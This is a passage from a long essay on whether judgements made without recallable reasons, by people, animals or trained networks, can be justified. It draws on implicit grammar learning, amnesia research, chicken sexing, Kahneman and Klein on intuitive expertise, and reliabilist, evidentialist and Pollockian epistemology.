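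With TabPFN, a user can delete a false row from the table and run the network again. A mistake in the artificial tables used to train the network can't be removed this way, because it has already shaped the weights, and it can affect the predictions for every real table. Pollock's reasoner is in a similar position when she learns that some of the animals used to train her cat-detector were not cats. She can overrule its judgement, but she can't work out what it would have been without those animals.

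## Do people and animals generalise without consulting remembered cases?

Pollock and Oved relied mostly on introspection when they argued that people recognise cats without recalling earlier ones. Experiments can provide better evidence. A researcher who teaches people a new category knows exactly which cases they have seen, and can test separately whether they remember those cases and whether they can classify new ones.

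### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

The American psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the best-known task of this kind in 1967. It uses a finite-state grammar, a diagram of points and arrows with a letter on each arrow. Anyone who follows the arrows from the entrance to an exit and writes down the letters produces a legal string. For example, a grammar might require a T, then any number of Ps, then an S, so that TS and TPPS are legal but TPT isn't. Participants study legal strings, usually without knowing that there are any rules. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules and asks them to sort new strings into legal and illegal. They typically get about 70% right, but according to the review *Implicit learning*, they still can't say what the rules are.

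Abrams and Reber (1988) describe two standard marks of an implicit process: people acquire the knowledge unconsciously and automatically, and the knowledge is abstract and consists of rules. Critics have questioned whether the grammar task demonstrates either.

A score above 50% isn't necessarily evidence of learning, even when half the test strings are legal. In *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, Rolf Reber and Perruchet list 16 experiments in which people took the test with no training, and their accuracy ranged from 45% to 60%. Some sets of test strings evidently contain cues that people can use without having studied anything, so a trained group that scores 58% may have learned very little.

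Participants may also have learned something simpler than the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, proposed that they learn which pairs of letters occur together. Participants were very poor at identifying illegal strings made entirely of legal pairs in the wrong places, though still better than chance. In another experiment, the pairs that people could consciously recognise were enough to account for how well others did on the standard test. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that participants' judgements of isolated parts of strings could account for their performance on whole ones. Someone who can't describe the grammar may still be able to say that P never follows S, and knowledge of that kind may be all the test requires.

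### Classifying new strings with amnesia

If participants rely on conscious memories of the strings or their parts, people with amnesia should do badly. Knowlton, Ramus and Squire (1992), in *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia*, gave the task to 13 amnesic patients and 14 people with normal memory. The patients classified new strings as well as the controls did, but they were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. When told to compare each new string with the studied ones, the patients classified worse than the controls, and worse than they did without that instruction.

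The patients might still have remembered fragments. Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition*, therefore looked at fragments separately from rules. They counted how often each pair and triple of letters in a test string had appeared during training, then chose legal and illegal strings with nearly the same average count (7.2 and 7.0). They told participants to go by "gut feeling". The table gives the percentage of strings each group accepted as legal.

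| Test strings | 18 controls | 11 amnesic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, common fragments | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| Legal, rare fragments | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| Illegal, common fragments | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Illegal, rare fragments | 28.1% | 30.7% |

Both groups had learned about fragments, since they accepted illegal strings much more often when those strings contained common fragments. But they also accepted more legal strings than illegal ones, which fragment counts can't explain. In a second experiment, Knowlton and Squire asked which fragments had appeared in training. Controls got 67.4% right and patients got 57.7%, marginally above chance. So the patients' conscious memory of the fragments was too poor to explain why they classified as well as controls.

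These effects are small. The acceptance rates in the table give an overall accuracy of about 61% for controls and 59% for patients, which is close to what some untrained groups achieve. Controls and patients had both studied the strings, so comparing them can't show how much of that accuracy came from training. The effect of fragments is better evidence of learning, because the fragment counts depend on which strings people studied.

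Knowlton and Squire also replaced the letters. Participants studied strings in one set of letters and classified strings in another, so remembering fragments of the studied strings was no help. Controls' accuracy fell from 59.9% to 56.1% with one pair of grammars and from 65.5% to 60.7% with another. Both groups stayed above 50%, which Knowlton and Squire took as evidence of abstract knowledge. However, a single remembered string can also help with new letters. Someone who remembers MXVVVM may notice that BDCCCD has the same pattern of repetition except at the end. In earlier experiments, Brooks and Vokey found that people given new letters were more likely to accept strings that resembled a studied one in this way.

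### The same results from one store of cases

Amnesic patients can evidently classify without recollecting the cases, but they might still be using stored memories of them. In *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, Nosofsky and Zaki (1998) argued that a single store of cases would produce the same results if amnesia only made the stored cases harder to tell apart.

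*Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory* (Curtis, 2017) describes an experiment with dot patterns that Knowlton and Squire published in 1993. Participants saw 40 distortions of a prototype, but not the prototype itself, and then judged whether each of 84 test patterns belonged to the same category. For the recognition test, they saw five patterns eight times each and then had to tell them from five new ones. Patients with amnesia did as well as controls at judging category membership but much worse at recognition.

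Nosofsky and Zaki's model keeps every studied pattern and, like a kernel machine, adds up the new pattern's similarities to all of them. It computes each similarity by raising a rating of how alike two patterns look to a power c, which represents how sharply memory distinguishes them. The chance of answering "yes" is

S/(S + k),

where S is the total similarity and k sets how much similarity is required. The values of c that best fitted the data were 5.18 for controls and 2.99 for patients.

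To illustrate how this can work with invented ratings, suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a member of the category has a rating of 0.7 with each of the 40 studied patterns, and a random pattern has 0.5. With c = 5, the totals are 40 × 0.7⁵ = 6.7 and 40 × 0.5⁵ = 1.25. If k balances the two kinds of error, 70% of answers are right. Weakening memory by lowering c to 3 reduces this to 62%. For the recognition test, suppose that all the patterns have a rating of 0.4 with one another. An old pattern matches its own record perfectly, which contributes 1, so with c = 5 its total is 1 + 4 × 0.4⁵ = 1.04, compared with 0.05 for a new pattern. Accuracy is then 82%, but it falls to 66% with c = 3. The drop is 16 percentage points in recognition and 8 in classification. Recognition suffers more because it depends on one exact match standing out, while a member of the category resembles all 40 patterns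 and so keeps a higher total than a random pattern even when memory blurs them.

Healthy people show a similar pattern when their memory is weaker. Nosofsky and Zaki tested people after different delays and got results close to those of Knowlton and Squire. In a grammar-task experiment described by Curtis, Jamieson, Holmes and Mewhort (2010) gave some people six seconds to study each string and others a tenth of a second. The two groups classified new strings equally well, but those with less time were worse at recognising old ones.

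*Journey to the Center of the Category* (Smith and Minda, 2001) defended the older interpretation. Curtis explains that Nosofsky and Zaki had taken their similarity ratings from people who had just learned the category, and who might already have formed an idea of the prototype that influenced their ratings. When Smith and Minda used an objective measure of similarity, the model fitted badly. Curtis answered with another model that stores only individual cases and doesn't use anyone's ratings. He represented amnesia by recording only 20% of each case's features, compared with 70% for controls, and reproduced the dot-pattern results.

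The two accounts differ on how weak memory should affect classification. If classification uses the same store as recognition, amnesic patients should be slightly worse at it, and experiments with a dozen patients could easily miss the difference. Curtis reports that Zaki (2004) pooled the published studies and found a reliable deficit in classification, smaller than the one in recognition. This favours a single store, though it would also fit two stores if amnesia slightly damages the one used for classification.

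E.P., a profoundly amnesic patient, recognised patterns no better than chance but classified them almost normally. *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* calls this combination more challenging for exemplar models, which rely on a single memory store, than a large but partial impairment in recognition. But Palmeri and Flanery (1999), in *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training*, offered evidence that people can do well on such tests without having seen any training patterns. About half of the 84 test patterns are variations on the same prototype, which itself appears four times, so an attentive person can discover the category during the test. E.P.'s score may therefore not reflect anything he had retained from training. A better test would prevent people from learning the category from the test patterns themselves.

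The opposite impairment would also help separate the accounts. People with Parkinson's disease have failed to learn a task in which combinations of cues predict one of two outcomes, even though they remembered the training session. Amnesic patients learned the task normally but remembered the session poorly. Blurred memory can't explain both results, so a single-store account must include another difference, perhaps in how people learn from feedback. Curtis's model also failed to reproduce a double dissociation of this kind, between recognising words and identifying them when they are briefly flashed.

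The answer may also vary with the material. Kolodny (1994), in *Memory Processes in Classification Learning*, asked amnesic patients to classify dot patterns and paintings by three Italian Renaissance artists. The patients classified the dot patterns normally but were severely impaired with the paintings, which controls found much easier to recognise than the dot patterns. People may well rely on remembering individual cases when those cases are memorable. Since different procedures can produce identical answers, classifications alone may never show what the brain stores. Under either account, though, an amnesic patient can't say which strings support her verdict or how many there were.

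### Could the learning itself be reasoning?

In *The Propositional Nature of Human Associative Learning*, Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond (2009) argued that people learn by forming beliefs about how events are related, such as "apples cause the rash", and reasoning about them, rather than by forming links between events automatically. In their view, unconscious processes of perception and memory retrieval assist learning but don't produce it.

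Much of the debate concerns an effect called blocking. Suppose participants learn that a patient has an allergic reaction after eating apples. Later they learn that he also reacts to apples with beans, and to carrots with dates. They then rate beans as a less likely cause than carrots or dates, although all three foods preceded a reaction equally often.

Associative theories explain blocking by prediction error, the difference between what the learner expects and what happens. As Thorwart and Livesey (2016), in *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes*, set out the standard model, the change in a cue's strength V is proportional to

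λ − ΣV,

where λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and ΣV is the total strength of the cues present. After enough meals of apples alone, apples have a strength of about 1. When beans join them the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so beans gain nothing. Carrots and dates both start at 0, so the first error is 1. They share the gains and each ends up at about 0.5.

But participants could also reach the same answer by reasoning. If two causes together should produce a worse reaction than one, and adding beans made the reaction no worse, then beans aren't a cause. Thorwart and Livesey review experiments that support this explanation. Blocking becomes stronger when instructions or earlier training lead people to believe that effects add up. In another experiment, abstract symbols appeared shortly before a tank might explode. Participants rated the same symbols differently depending on whether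 the cover story called them weapons or indicator lights. A mechanism that registers only which events occur together shouldn't be affected by the story.

Thorwart and Livesey reply that associative models never ruled out other influences on behaviour. Reasoning might change how people represent the cues or how they turn an expectation into a response. It might also contribute to the expectation used to compute the prediction error. They concede that existing models cover little of this, and that researchers still dispute whether people can learn associations without awareness.

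An experiment that varied the time available provides a more direct answer to Mitchell and colleagues. Participants saw pairs of objects on a screen that were usually followed by a dot. The first object of one pair was also usually followed by the dot when it appeared alone, while the first object of the other pair usually wasn't. If people take these solo appearances into account, they should expect the dot less after the second object of the first pair, as with the beans. Participants with unlimited time showed this effect only if the instructions had told them that some objects had the power to make the dot appear. With that hint, they predicted the dot 58% of the time after the second object of the first pair and 87% after that of the second pair. Without it, the figures were 69% and 67%. Other participants had to press a key within a quarter of a second of the dot's appearance, and they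 showed the effect with or without the hint. If reasoning alone produced the effect, people without the hint would have had to reason only when they had no time for it. That seems unlikely, so a second, faster process probably contributes.

Pierre Perruchet had found a similar conflict in 1985 with puffs of air to the eye. A puff followed a tone on half the trials. After a run of puffs, people consciously expected the next one less, apparently because they thought the run was due to end, but the blink they had learned to make at the tone became more likely.

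People may not reason each time they predict, even if Mitchell and colleagues are right about learning. Someone may work out that beans are harmless, forget the meals that showed it, and later just feel that beans are safe. In that case the reasoning happened during learning, as in amortised inference, and the person can no longer consult the evidence behind it.

### What chicken sexers can say

Hatcheries want to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching, because males are useless for egg production. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent and looks for about half a second at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey quotes one sexer recalling, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Such reports interest philosophers because they seem to describe knowledge without reasons. The invented character Truetemp is a similar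 case, since he has reliable beliefs about the temperature but no idea why.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the sexers were seeing. They observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important region in 18 published pictures. They compared the circled regions and noticed that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or concave in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

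To test this cue, Biederman and Shiffrar asked 36 students and staff at two universities, who knew nothing about chicks, to sort 18 pictures by intuition after telling them that half showed males. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and what shape to look for. The other group got no help. Both groups sorted the pictures again in a new order, and five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience sorted them too. The second column of the table weights each picture by how common its type is among real chicks.

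| Group | Pictures correct | Weighted by how common the type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The novices who got no instructions did slightly worse the second time, falling from 59.0% to 54.1%, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. Instruction also changed which pictures novices got wrong. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between novices' and professionals' accuracy rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards, which was higher than the correlation of 0.57 between two halves of the professional group.

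The novices hadn't become better sexers than the professionals, who say they reach about 99% accuracy at work. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. The professionals never missed the most common types, but all five missed one picture of a female that Carlson had called "difficult". Biederman and Shiffrar partly blame the photograph, which made her concave bead look convex. With a live chick, a sexer can gently squeeze the bead and watch its shape change. The novices had also learned nothing about handling chicks, which takes considerable skill.

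Still, the study weakens the claim that no one can put this skill into words. Someone who watched an expert and compared examples could describe the main cue on one sheet of paper. Some of the sexers already used part of that description, calling males "round" and females "pointy". None of them remembered seeing a diagram like the one on the sheet during training. They had learned by sexing live birds, which experts then checked. Horsey draws a similar conclusion from reading and birdwatching, where people feel they recognise a whole at a glance but are probably using particular features. He thinks such skills are hard to learn because learners don't know which features to attend to.

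The sexers' own descriptions also suggest that they used remembered cases. They said they looked at the bead, but also that they matched chicks to "types", and one sexer counted 45 types for each sex. They estimated that reaching 95% accuracy took 2.4 months on average, and that reaching their best took over three years. They had a financial reason to learn the rare types. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer who was right 95% of the time would have lost 0.8 cents per bird. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that experts use the simple cue for most chicks and match the unusual ones to particular types. If so, the part of the skill that is hardest to explain may also depend most on past cases. This is a conjecture, because similar errors don't prove a similar process and the experiment didn't test which cues professionals use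 on live birds.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues by asking about specific incidents. Some cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used the cues to train new nurses. An expert who answers a general question with "I just know" may therefore be honest, even though careful questioning can recover more.

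### Pigeons and medical images

Animals can't give reasons for their judgements, so researchers have to rely on how the animals treat new cases. In *Pigeons as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) used food rewards to train pigeons to classify medical images. The birds learned to tell benign from malignant breast tissue in microscope images, and to spot small calcium deposits and sort suspicious masses in mammograms.

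The birds then did well with new images of the tissue and the calcium deposits, but not of the masses, which people also find difficult. For the masses, they had apparently memorised which response to each training image earned food. Their success in training didn't reveal this, because a bird can respond correctly to familiar images either by memorising them or by learning to recognise the disease. Success with new images shows that a bird can generalise, but not whether it compares them with remembered images or relies on a summary of those images.

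### Knowing that one knows

A person who can't give reasons for a judgement might still be able to say how far to trust it. Zoltan Dienes has used two tests of this in grammar experiments, where participants rate their confidence after judging each string. The guessing criterion uses only the answers that participants call guesses. If they get more of these right than they would by chance, they know something without being aware that they know it. The zero-correlation criterion compares confidence in right and wrong answers. If participants are no more confident when they are right, they can't tell which of their judgements come from knowledge.

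People in grammar experiments often say they are guessing while sorting strings better than chance. For example, someone who says she is guessing on 40 strings but gets 26 right has 50% confidence and 65% accuracy, so she is underconfident. The result is hard to interpret because some people may say "guess" when they mean a weak hunch. The baseline also matters, because some untrained groups score as high as 60%.

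Dienes separates knowing that a string is grammatical from knowing what makes it grammatical. Native speakers of English are rightly sure that "she have gone" is wrong, though many couldn't state the rule. So a person can be justifiably confident in a judgement without knowing what it is based on. Whether we should trust a judgement less because the person can't explain it depends on how their confidence arose.

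Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings to mind an answer stored in memory. It requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Such an environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where a good player can learn which bets are favourable.

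Chicken sexing meets both conditions. A chick has a definite sex that is usually visible in the bead, and an expert checks the answers during training. When professionals disagreed about a bird, they cut it open to check. Picking individual shares meets neither condition well, because the price already reflects any valid public information and luck makes the feedback ambiguous.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He infected them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands, so his record of correct predictions would have looked excellent. A track record is good evidence of insight only if making the predictions doesn't help cause the predicted outcomes.

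It can be hard to tell whether an environment is regular. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is close to impossible, partly because experts in a 15-year study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock did no better than untrained newspaper readers. But experts' failures don't prove that an environment lacks useful cues, because people can fail to learn cues that are there. Kahneman and Klein note that statistical formulas can find and consistently apply weak regularities that people don't. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas did better than human judges in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8.

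The two conditions apply to tasks rather than professions. A financial analyst may be good at predicting how well a firm's products will sell but unable to judge whether its shares are underpriced. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and consider it typical. It is a common source of overconfidence, because success at one task makes people trust their judgement on a related task where they have had little useful feedback.

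The feeling of certainty doesn't reliably separate well-supported intuitions from poorly supported ones. Some experts do notice when a situation is abnormal, as when a physician sees that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease. But Kahneman and Klein argue that people are much worse at detecting where their own intuitions come from. An answer based on long practice and one based on a crude rule of thumb can come to mind with the same ease. Confidence often depends on how well the available information hangs together, so several flimsy reports that repeat one another can produce more confidence than they warrant.

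Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in 1955. After watching and interviewing a candidate, he felt that he knew the person and could predict how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Even after learning this, he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

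## Is a prediction justified if the predictor cannot give its reasons?

Kahneman's confidence in his assessments of officer candidates was unjustified on almost any view, because he had seen how poorly those assessments predicted performance. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is usually right but can't say why is justified. Some think being usually right is enough, while others think a justified believer must have reasons available.

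The answer can differ for a predictor and for the people who rely on it. A forager who burned her notebook may be justified in believing that a mushroom is edible, even if a companion who knows nothing about her isn't justified in taking her word. The difference is greater for machines, because it is doubtful that a trained network has beliefs at all, whereas its users do. We can still ask whether the network's outputs have the right kind of support.

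### Reliability as enough

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, a view called reliabilism. Nobody thinks that confused reasoning, wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation justifies a belief, and these all tend to produce error, whereas perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly produce true beliefs. Reliabilism also explains why justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far away, because brief, distant looks mislead more often. Likewise, a generalisation from varied cases is better justified than one from a narrow group.

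Some processes start from earlier beliefs and can't be expected to produce true beliefs if those are false. Goldman therefore requires only that they be conditionally reliable, meaning that they mostly produce true beliefs from true ones. A belief is justified if every step in its history was reliable or conditionally reliable. So the forager's method of fitting the weights must generally turn accurate records into accurate predictions, and her records must have come from a reliable source. If she had copied the labels from a liar, her predictions wouldn't be justified, however carefully she fitted the weights.

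On this account, she doesn't need to know the history or be able to defend her belief. In *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, the philosopher David Papineau argues for a similar view of knowledge by asking what people want knowledge for. They want to avoid error, but they can't do so by looking through their beliefs and discarding the false ones, because believing something already means taking it to be true. Instead, they have to make sure they acquire beliefs in ways that generally yield truths. These ways need not be conscious, and people can improve unconscious ones by rote learning or by adjusting the instruments they rely on.

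Papineau also holds that confidence in a prediction should match the reliability of the method behind it. If a method of forecasting rain is right 95% of the time, it supports a degree of belief of 0.95 rather than certainty. Someone who stakes more than nineteen pounds to win one pound on its forecasts is making a mistake.

### The clairvoyant and the thermometer in the head

Internalists hold that justification depends on what is available from the believer's own point of view. Their best-known arguments use invented cases, which Nagel (2012) quotes and analyses in *Knowledge and Reliability*. In one by Laurence BonJour, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having this power. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour argues that Norman ought to dismiss the belief as a hunch because, as far as Norman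 can tell, he has no way of knowing where the President is.

In a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and gives him matching thoughts. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks a thermometer. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says that Mr Truetemp surely doesn't know this.

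Goldman shares the intuition that such people lack knowledge, but he explains it away. He thinks people judge a way of forming beliefs by comparing it with familiar good and bad examples. Truetemp's method involves no sensory experience, so it doesn't match any good example, and people fail to notice that it is reliable. Nagel finds this explanation incomplete, because a failure to match anything familiar might explain why people have no clear reaction to Truetemp, but not why they have a negative one.

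Her own explanation is that the stories contain an extra step. The device causes Truetemp to think of a temperature, and then he accepts the thought. People usually accept thoughts automatically, but a strange thought or high stakes make them stop and consider where the thought came from. For example, if the police question someone after a fatal poisoning, she will try hard to work out whether she is remembering today's breakfast or yesterday's. Such deliberate checking is reliable only if the person has relevant material in mind. Truetemp has none and accepts the thought anyway, which is generally a bad way to form beliefs. If the device read five degrees too high, he would accept those thoughts too. His beliefs are all true, but the process as a whole doesn't tend towards truth, so a reliabilist can agree that they are unjustified.

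An internalist could change the Truetemp story so that the device shuts down whenever it becomes inaccurate. Nagel replies that what people recognise as acceptance works through conscious material, so it is arbitrary to stipulate an acceptance that depends on a hidden switch. This reply is less convincing, because with such a switch Truetemp would hold these beliefs only when they were accurate, and it is hard to see why a reliabilist should care whether the process counts as ordinary acceptance.

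Nagel has another reply for cases like Norman's, in which the belief simply arises. BonJour criticises Norman for what he would be doing if he reflected and kept the belief, which doesn't show that anything was wrong with the belief before he reflected. Readers who have just imagined Norman searching for reasons find it hard to judge an unreflective Norman fairly. Nagel concludes that being blindly reliable is not wrong, though endorsing such a belief on reflection without any reasons would be. Papineau thinks that intuitions about test cases support both sides and can't settle the matter.

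### A user who doesn't check

With machines, the two steps that Nagel finds in Truetemp's story are divided between a program that makes a prediction and a person who accepts it. A doctor might see on a screen that a patient's mole has a 95% chance of being benign, and accept the figure without checking it or knowing anything about the program. The program may be highly reliable, but her belief also depends on her habit of accepting whatever the screen shows. If she would accept the output of any program on that screen, good or bad, then she is in Truetemp's position and Nagel's argument applies to her too. A machine's accuracy therefore doesn't by itself justify people in believing it.

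The argument doesn't apply to every user who fails to check, however. Truetemp doesn't know where his thoughts come from, but the doctor knows that her hospital supplied the program, which is some evidence that it works. The hidden switch seemed arbitrary in a story about someone's mind, but it is an ordinary arrangement for instruments. If the hospital tests the program every month and withdraws it when its accuracy falls, the doctor sees an answer only while the program is accurate. Accepting its answers unchecked is then part of a larger process that tends to produce true beliefs. A reliabilist can count her as justified even if she has never heard of the tests, while an internalist would want her to have some reason to think that someone carries them out.

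A patient who finds the same program online and believes it without checking has no such protection, so he may be unjustified in believing the same answer about the same mole.

Acceptance can also become reliable through experience. Nagel notes that people seem to need conscious evidence that a source is accurate before they can endorse it on reflection. A doctor who has compared a program's answers with hundreds of biopsy results may come to trust it automatically. Her trust is itself a learned association, and it meets the conditions for skilled intuition if the results were prompt and clear. But it is based on the patients she has seen, so it may not be sound for a different group.

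### Evidence that no longer exists

*Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985) defends an alternative to reliabilism, on which an attitude is justified if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. For instance, everyone should suspend judgement on whether the number of ducks in the world is even, since the evidence for each answer is equally strong. On this view, it doesn't matter how the person acquired the evidence or whether the resulting beliefs tend to be true.

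To assess how someone arrived at a belief, they add a further term: a belief is well-founded if the person holds it because of fitting evidence. If Alfred has good evidence for a conclusion but believes it because he likes the sound of the sentence, his belief is justified but not well-founded. Norman has no evidence about where the President is, so his belief is neither justified nor well-founded. Ordinary perception is different because it involves sensory experiences, and people have plenty of other evidence, including what others tell them, that such experiences are usually accurate.

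A person can base a belief on good evidence and still reason badly from it. Neta's *Two Legacies of Goldman's Epistemology* repeats John Turri's example of two men who know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play them. Both conclude that the Spurs will win, but one reasons validly, while the other follows a rule that lets him infer anything from any two premises. Only the first man is justified, and Goldman can explain this by saying that only his rule is reliable. Similarly, a network that receives all the relevant cases with each new input, as TabPFN does, may still use them badly.

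Evidentialism is harder to defend when the believer no longer has the evidence. Goldman describes someone who still holds a belief but has forgotten the compelling evidence she once had for it, so she could not justify it if asked. He holds that she is still justified, because justification depends on the belief's history. Under evidentialism, justification depends only on the evidence a person has now, so the view seems to imply that the forager lost her justification on the night she burned the notebook, even though her predictions did not change.

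An evidentialist can reply that the forager still has another kind of evidence. She remembers keeping a notebook, her answer comes with a feeling of confidence, and she knows that such memories are usually right. Feldman and Conee give a similar reply in *Internalism Defended*. But this evidence is about the forager rather than mushrooms, and she would have the same evidence if the notebook had been full of errors she had since forgotten. A reliabilist would say that a forager with such a faulty notebook is unjustified, while the evidentialist has to treat both foragers alike.

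This reply seems right as a judgement about how sensible the two foragers are, since neither can tell which kind of notebook she had. It is less useful to a companion who wants to know whether to eat the mushroom. It also doesn't work for a file of weights, which contains no memories of how anyone collected the data. The people who use the weights have to supply that kind of evidence, for example from records of the training data or from test results, so for machines evidentialism is mainly a theory of when users are justified.

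### Justified until something defeats it

John Pollock took a position between these views. Like the internalists, he thought justification depends on the person's own mental states, but he denied that every justified belief needs support from other beliefs. Pollock and Oved hold that a person is defeasibly justified in believing something if she believes it because it appears to her to be so. They count the output of a learned detector as an appearance of this kind. If a mushroom looks edible to an experienced forager, she has a reason to believe it is edible, even if she can't recall any cases or describe the look. Wishful thinking wouldn't give her such a reason.

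A detector is connected to the thing it detects in a way that depends on the conditions in which the person learned that connection. Pollock and Oved report that one of them had cataract surgery on one eye and was amazed that everything looked blue through it. The natural lens yellows with age, so a new one changes how every colour looks. At first, white things look blue to patients and red things look purple, but in time everything seems normal again. Pollock and Oved conclude that people have to learn what red things look like to them. A patient who has just had the operation shouldn't trust her usual judgements of colour, and if she knows what the operation does, she has a reason not to.

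Such a reason is a defeater, and Pollock distinguished two kinds. *Pollock and Cruz, Ch. 7*, by Hunsaker and Vicks, summarises the account he developed with Joseph Cruz, using the example of Bob, who sees a ball that looks red. If Bob learns that his colour blindness makes green things look red, he has a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe that the ball isn't red. If he learns that red lights are shining on the ball, he has an undercutting defeater. The ball may well be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

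Learning that the setting is new usually undercuts a prediction rather than rebutting it. Suppose the forager finds out that she has crossed into a country where an edible species has a poisonous lookalike. Her mushroom's appearance no longer supports the conclusion that it is edible, but the discovery doesn't show that it is poisonous.

Pollock and Cruz state more exactly when a reason is undercut. They rate the strength of a reason, r, from 0 to 1 and match it to a probability of ½(r + 1). The forager's 75% corresponds to a strength of 0.5, since ½(0.5 + 1) = 0.75. Her reason is undercut if she is in circumstances where a mushroom with that look is less than 75% likely to be edible. This would happen across the border if only 60% of mushrooms with that look were edible there, but not if 80% were.

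Often she will know only that the place is new, and will have no percentage to compare with her own. Novelty alone can't defeat a prediction, because every mushroom is new in some respect, even if only in the date she finds it. Pollock and Cruz restrict the circumstances that can defeat a judgement to kinds that support generalisation. For example, wearing rose-coloured glasses can defeat a judgement of colour, but "wearing rose-coloured glasses or born in 1998" can't, even though colour judgements might be unreliable among the people it describes.

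The forager needs a reason to think that the difference matters, and she can get one by treating her detector as the result of an induction. According to Hunsaker and Vicks, the most important defeater for a simple induction is that the sample may not fairly represent the population. If all 100 entries in the notebook came from one beech wood, they may not represent the mushrooms in a pine wood. But she can see this only if she remembers where the entries came from.

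McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, distinguishes losing a justification by forgetting from losing it through defeat, in which the ground for the belief remains but no longer supports it. Burning the notebook made defeaters harder for the forager to recognise, but it didn't defeat her predictions. If she also forgets that she learned in a beech wood, she can walk into a pine wood with no reason to doubt herself, and on Pollock's view she remains justified. It is odd that knowing less about her training should leave her better justified than a forager who remembers it and has doubts.

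Goldman partly avoids this result. He adds that a belief is unjustified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. A forager who could easily have asked a local about poisonous species may therefore be unjustified even if she had no doubts.

New information can also defeat explicit inferences. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock infers that his keys will fall when he drops them, but he would have to reconsider if he learned that a tornado was coming. A person who has stated her premises can see which of them the new information affects, whereas with a detector she has to work out what it depends on before she can tell whether a change matters.

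### What counts as an inference

The forager may not be making an inference at all when she relies on a learned association. Paul Boghossian holds that a person infers something only if she takes her premises to support it and draws the conclusion for that reason. This "taking condition" separates inference from cases in which one thought merely causes another. It also makes inference something a person does rather than something that happens in her. A forager who simply sees that a mushroom is edible doesn't meet the condition, and it is hard to find anything in a network's calculations that does.

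Alex Kiefer argues in *Literal Perceptual Inference* that the condition is either easy to meet or too strict. Taking premises to support a conclusion might just mean being disposed to draw it from them, which automatic processes can do. If it means more, the condition excludes too much, because people reach conclusions they dislike in spite of themselves, and someone can nap in the middle of a hard problem and wake with the solution, apparently having reasoned while asleep. Boghossian meant to describe only deliberate, conscious reasoning, but Kiefer sees no basis for assuming that unconscious reasoning is a different kind of thing.

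Kiefer, building on the work of Gilbert Harman, treats an inference as a change in what someone believes, or in how strongly they believe it, that makes their beliefs more coherent and tends to preserve truth. On this view, simple induction may be no different from association. How strongly rain supports the conclusion that the streets are wet depends on how often they are wet when it rains, and the strength of a learned association between the two depends on the same proportion among the cases observed.

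An obvious objection is that if inference has to preserve truth, nobody can infer badly. Kiefer suggests that people who seem to reason badly are reasoning well about the wrong problem. For example, someone who ignores how rare a disease is when interpreting a test reasons just as she should if half of all people had the disease. But one could redescribe almost any mistaken association as a correct inference about some other world. Kiefer's defence may therefore entitle the forager to call her prediction an inference, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to rely on that prediction when deciding whether to eat the mushroom.

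Cameron Buckner (2019), in *Rational Inference*, also allows inference without the taking condition. He argues that animals without language can make rational inferences by judging how similar a situation is to a category they know. The justification for such a judgement depends on whether the features it matches suit the animal's environment. It is therefore partly outside the animal and can disappear when the environment changes.

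Meeting the taking condition wouldn't guarantee justification either, because a person can be wrong about what supports what. It helps mainly by giving other people a claim to examine. If the forager says she takes white gills to be a sign of poison, a companion can ask how she knows.

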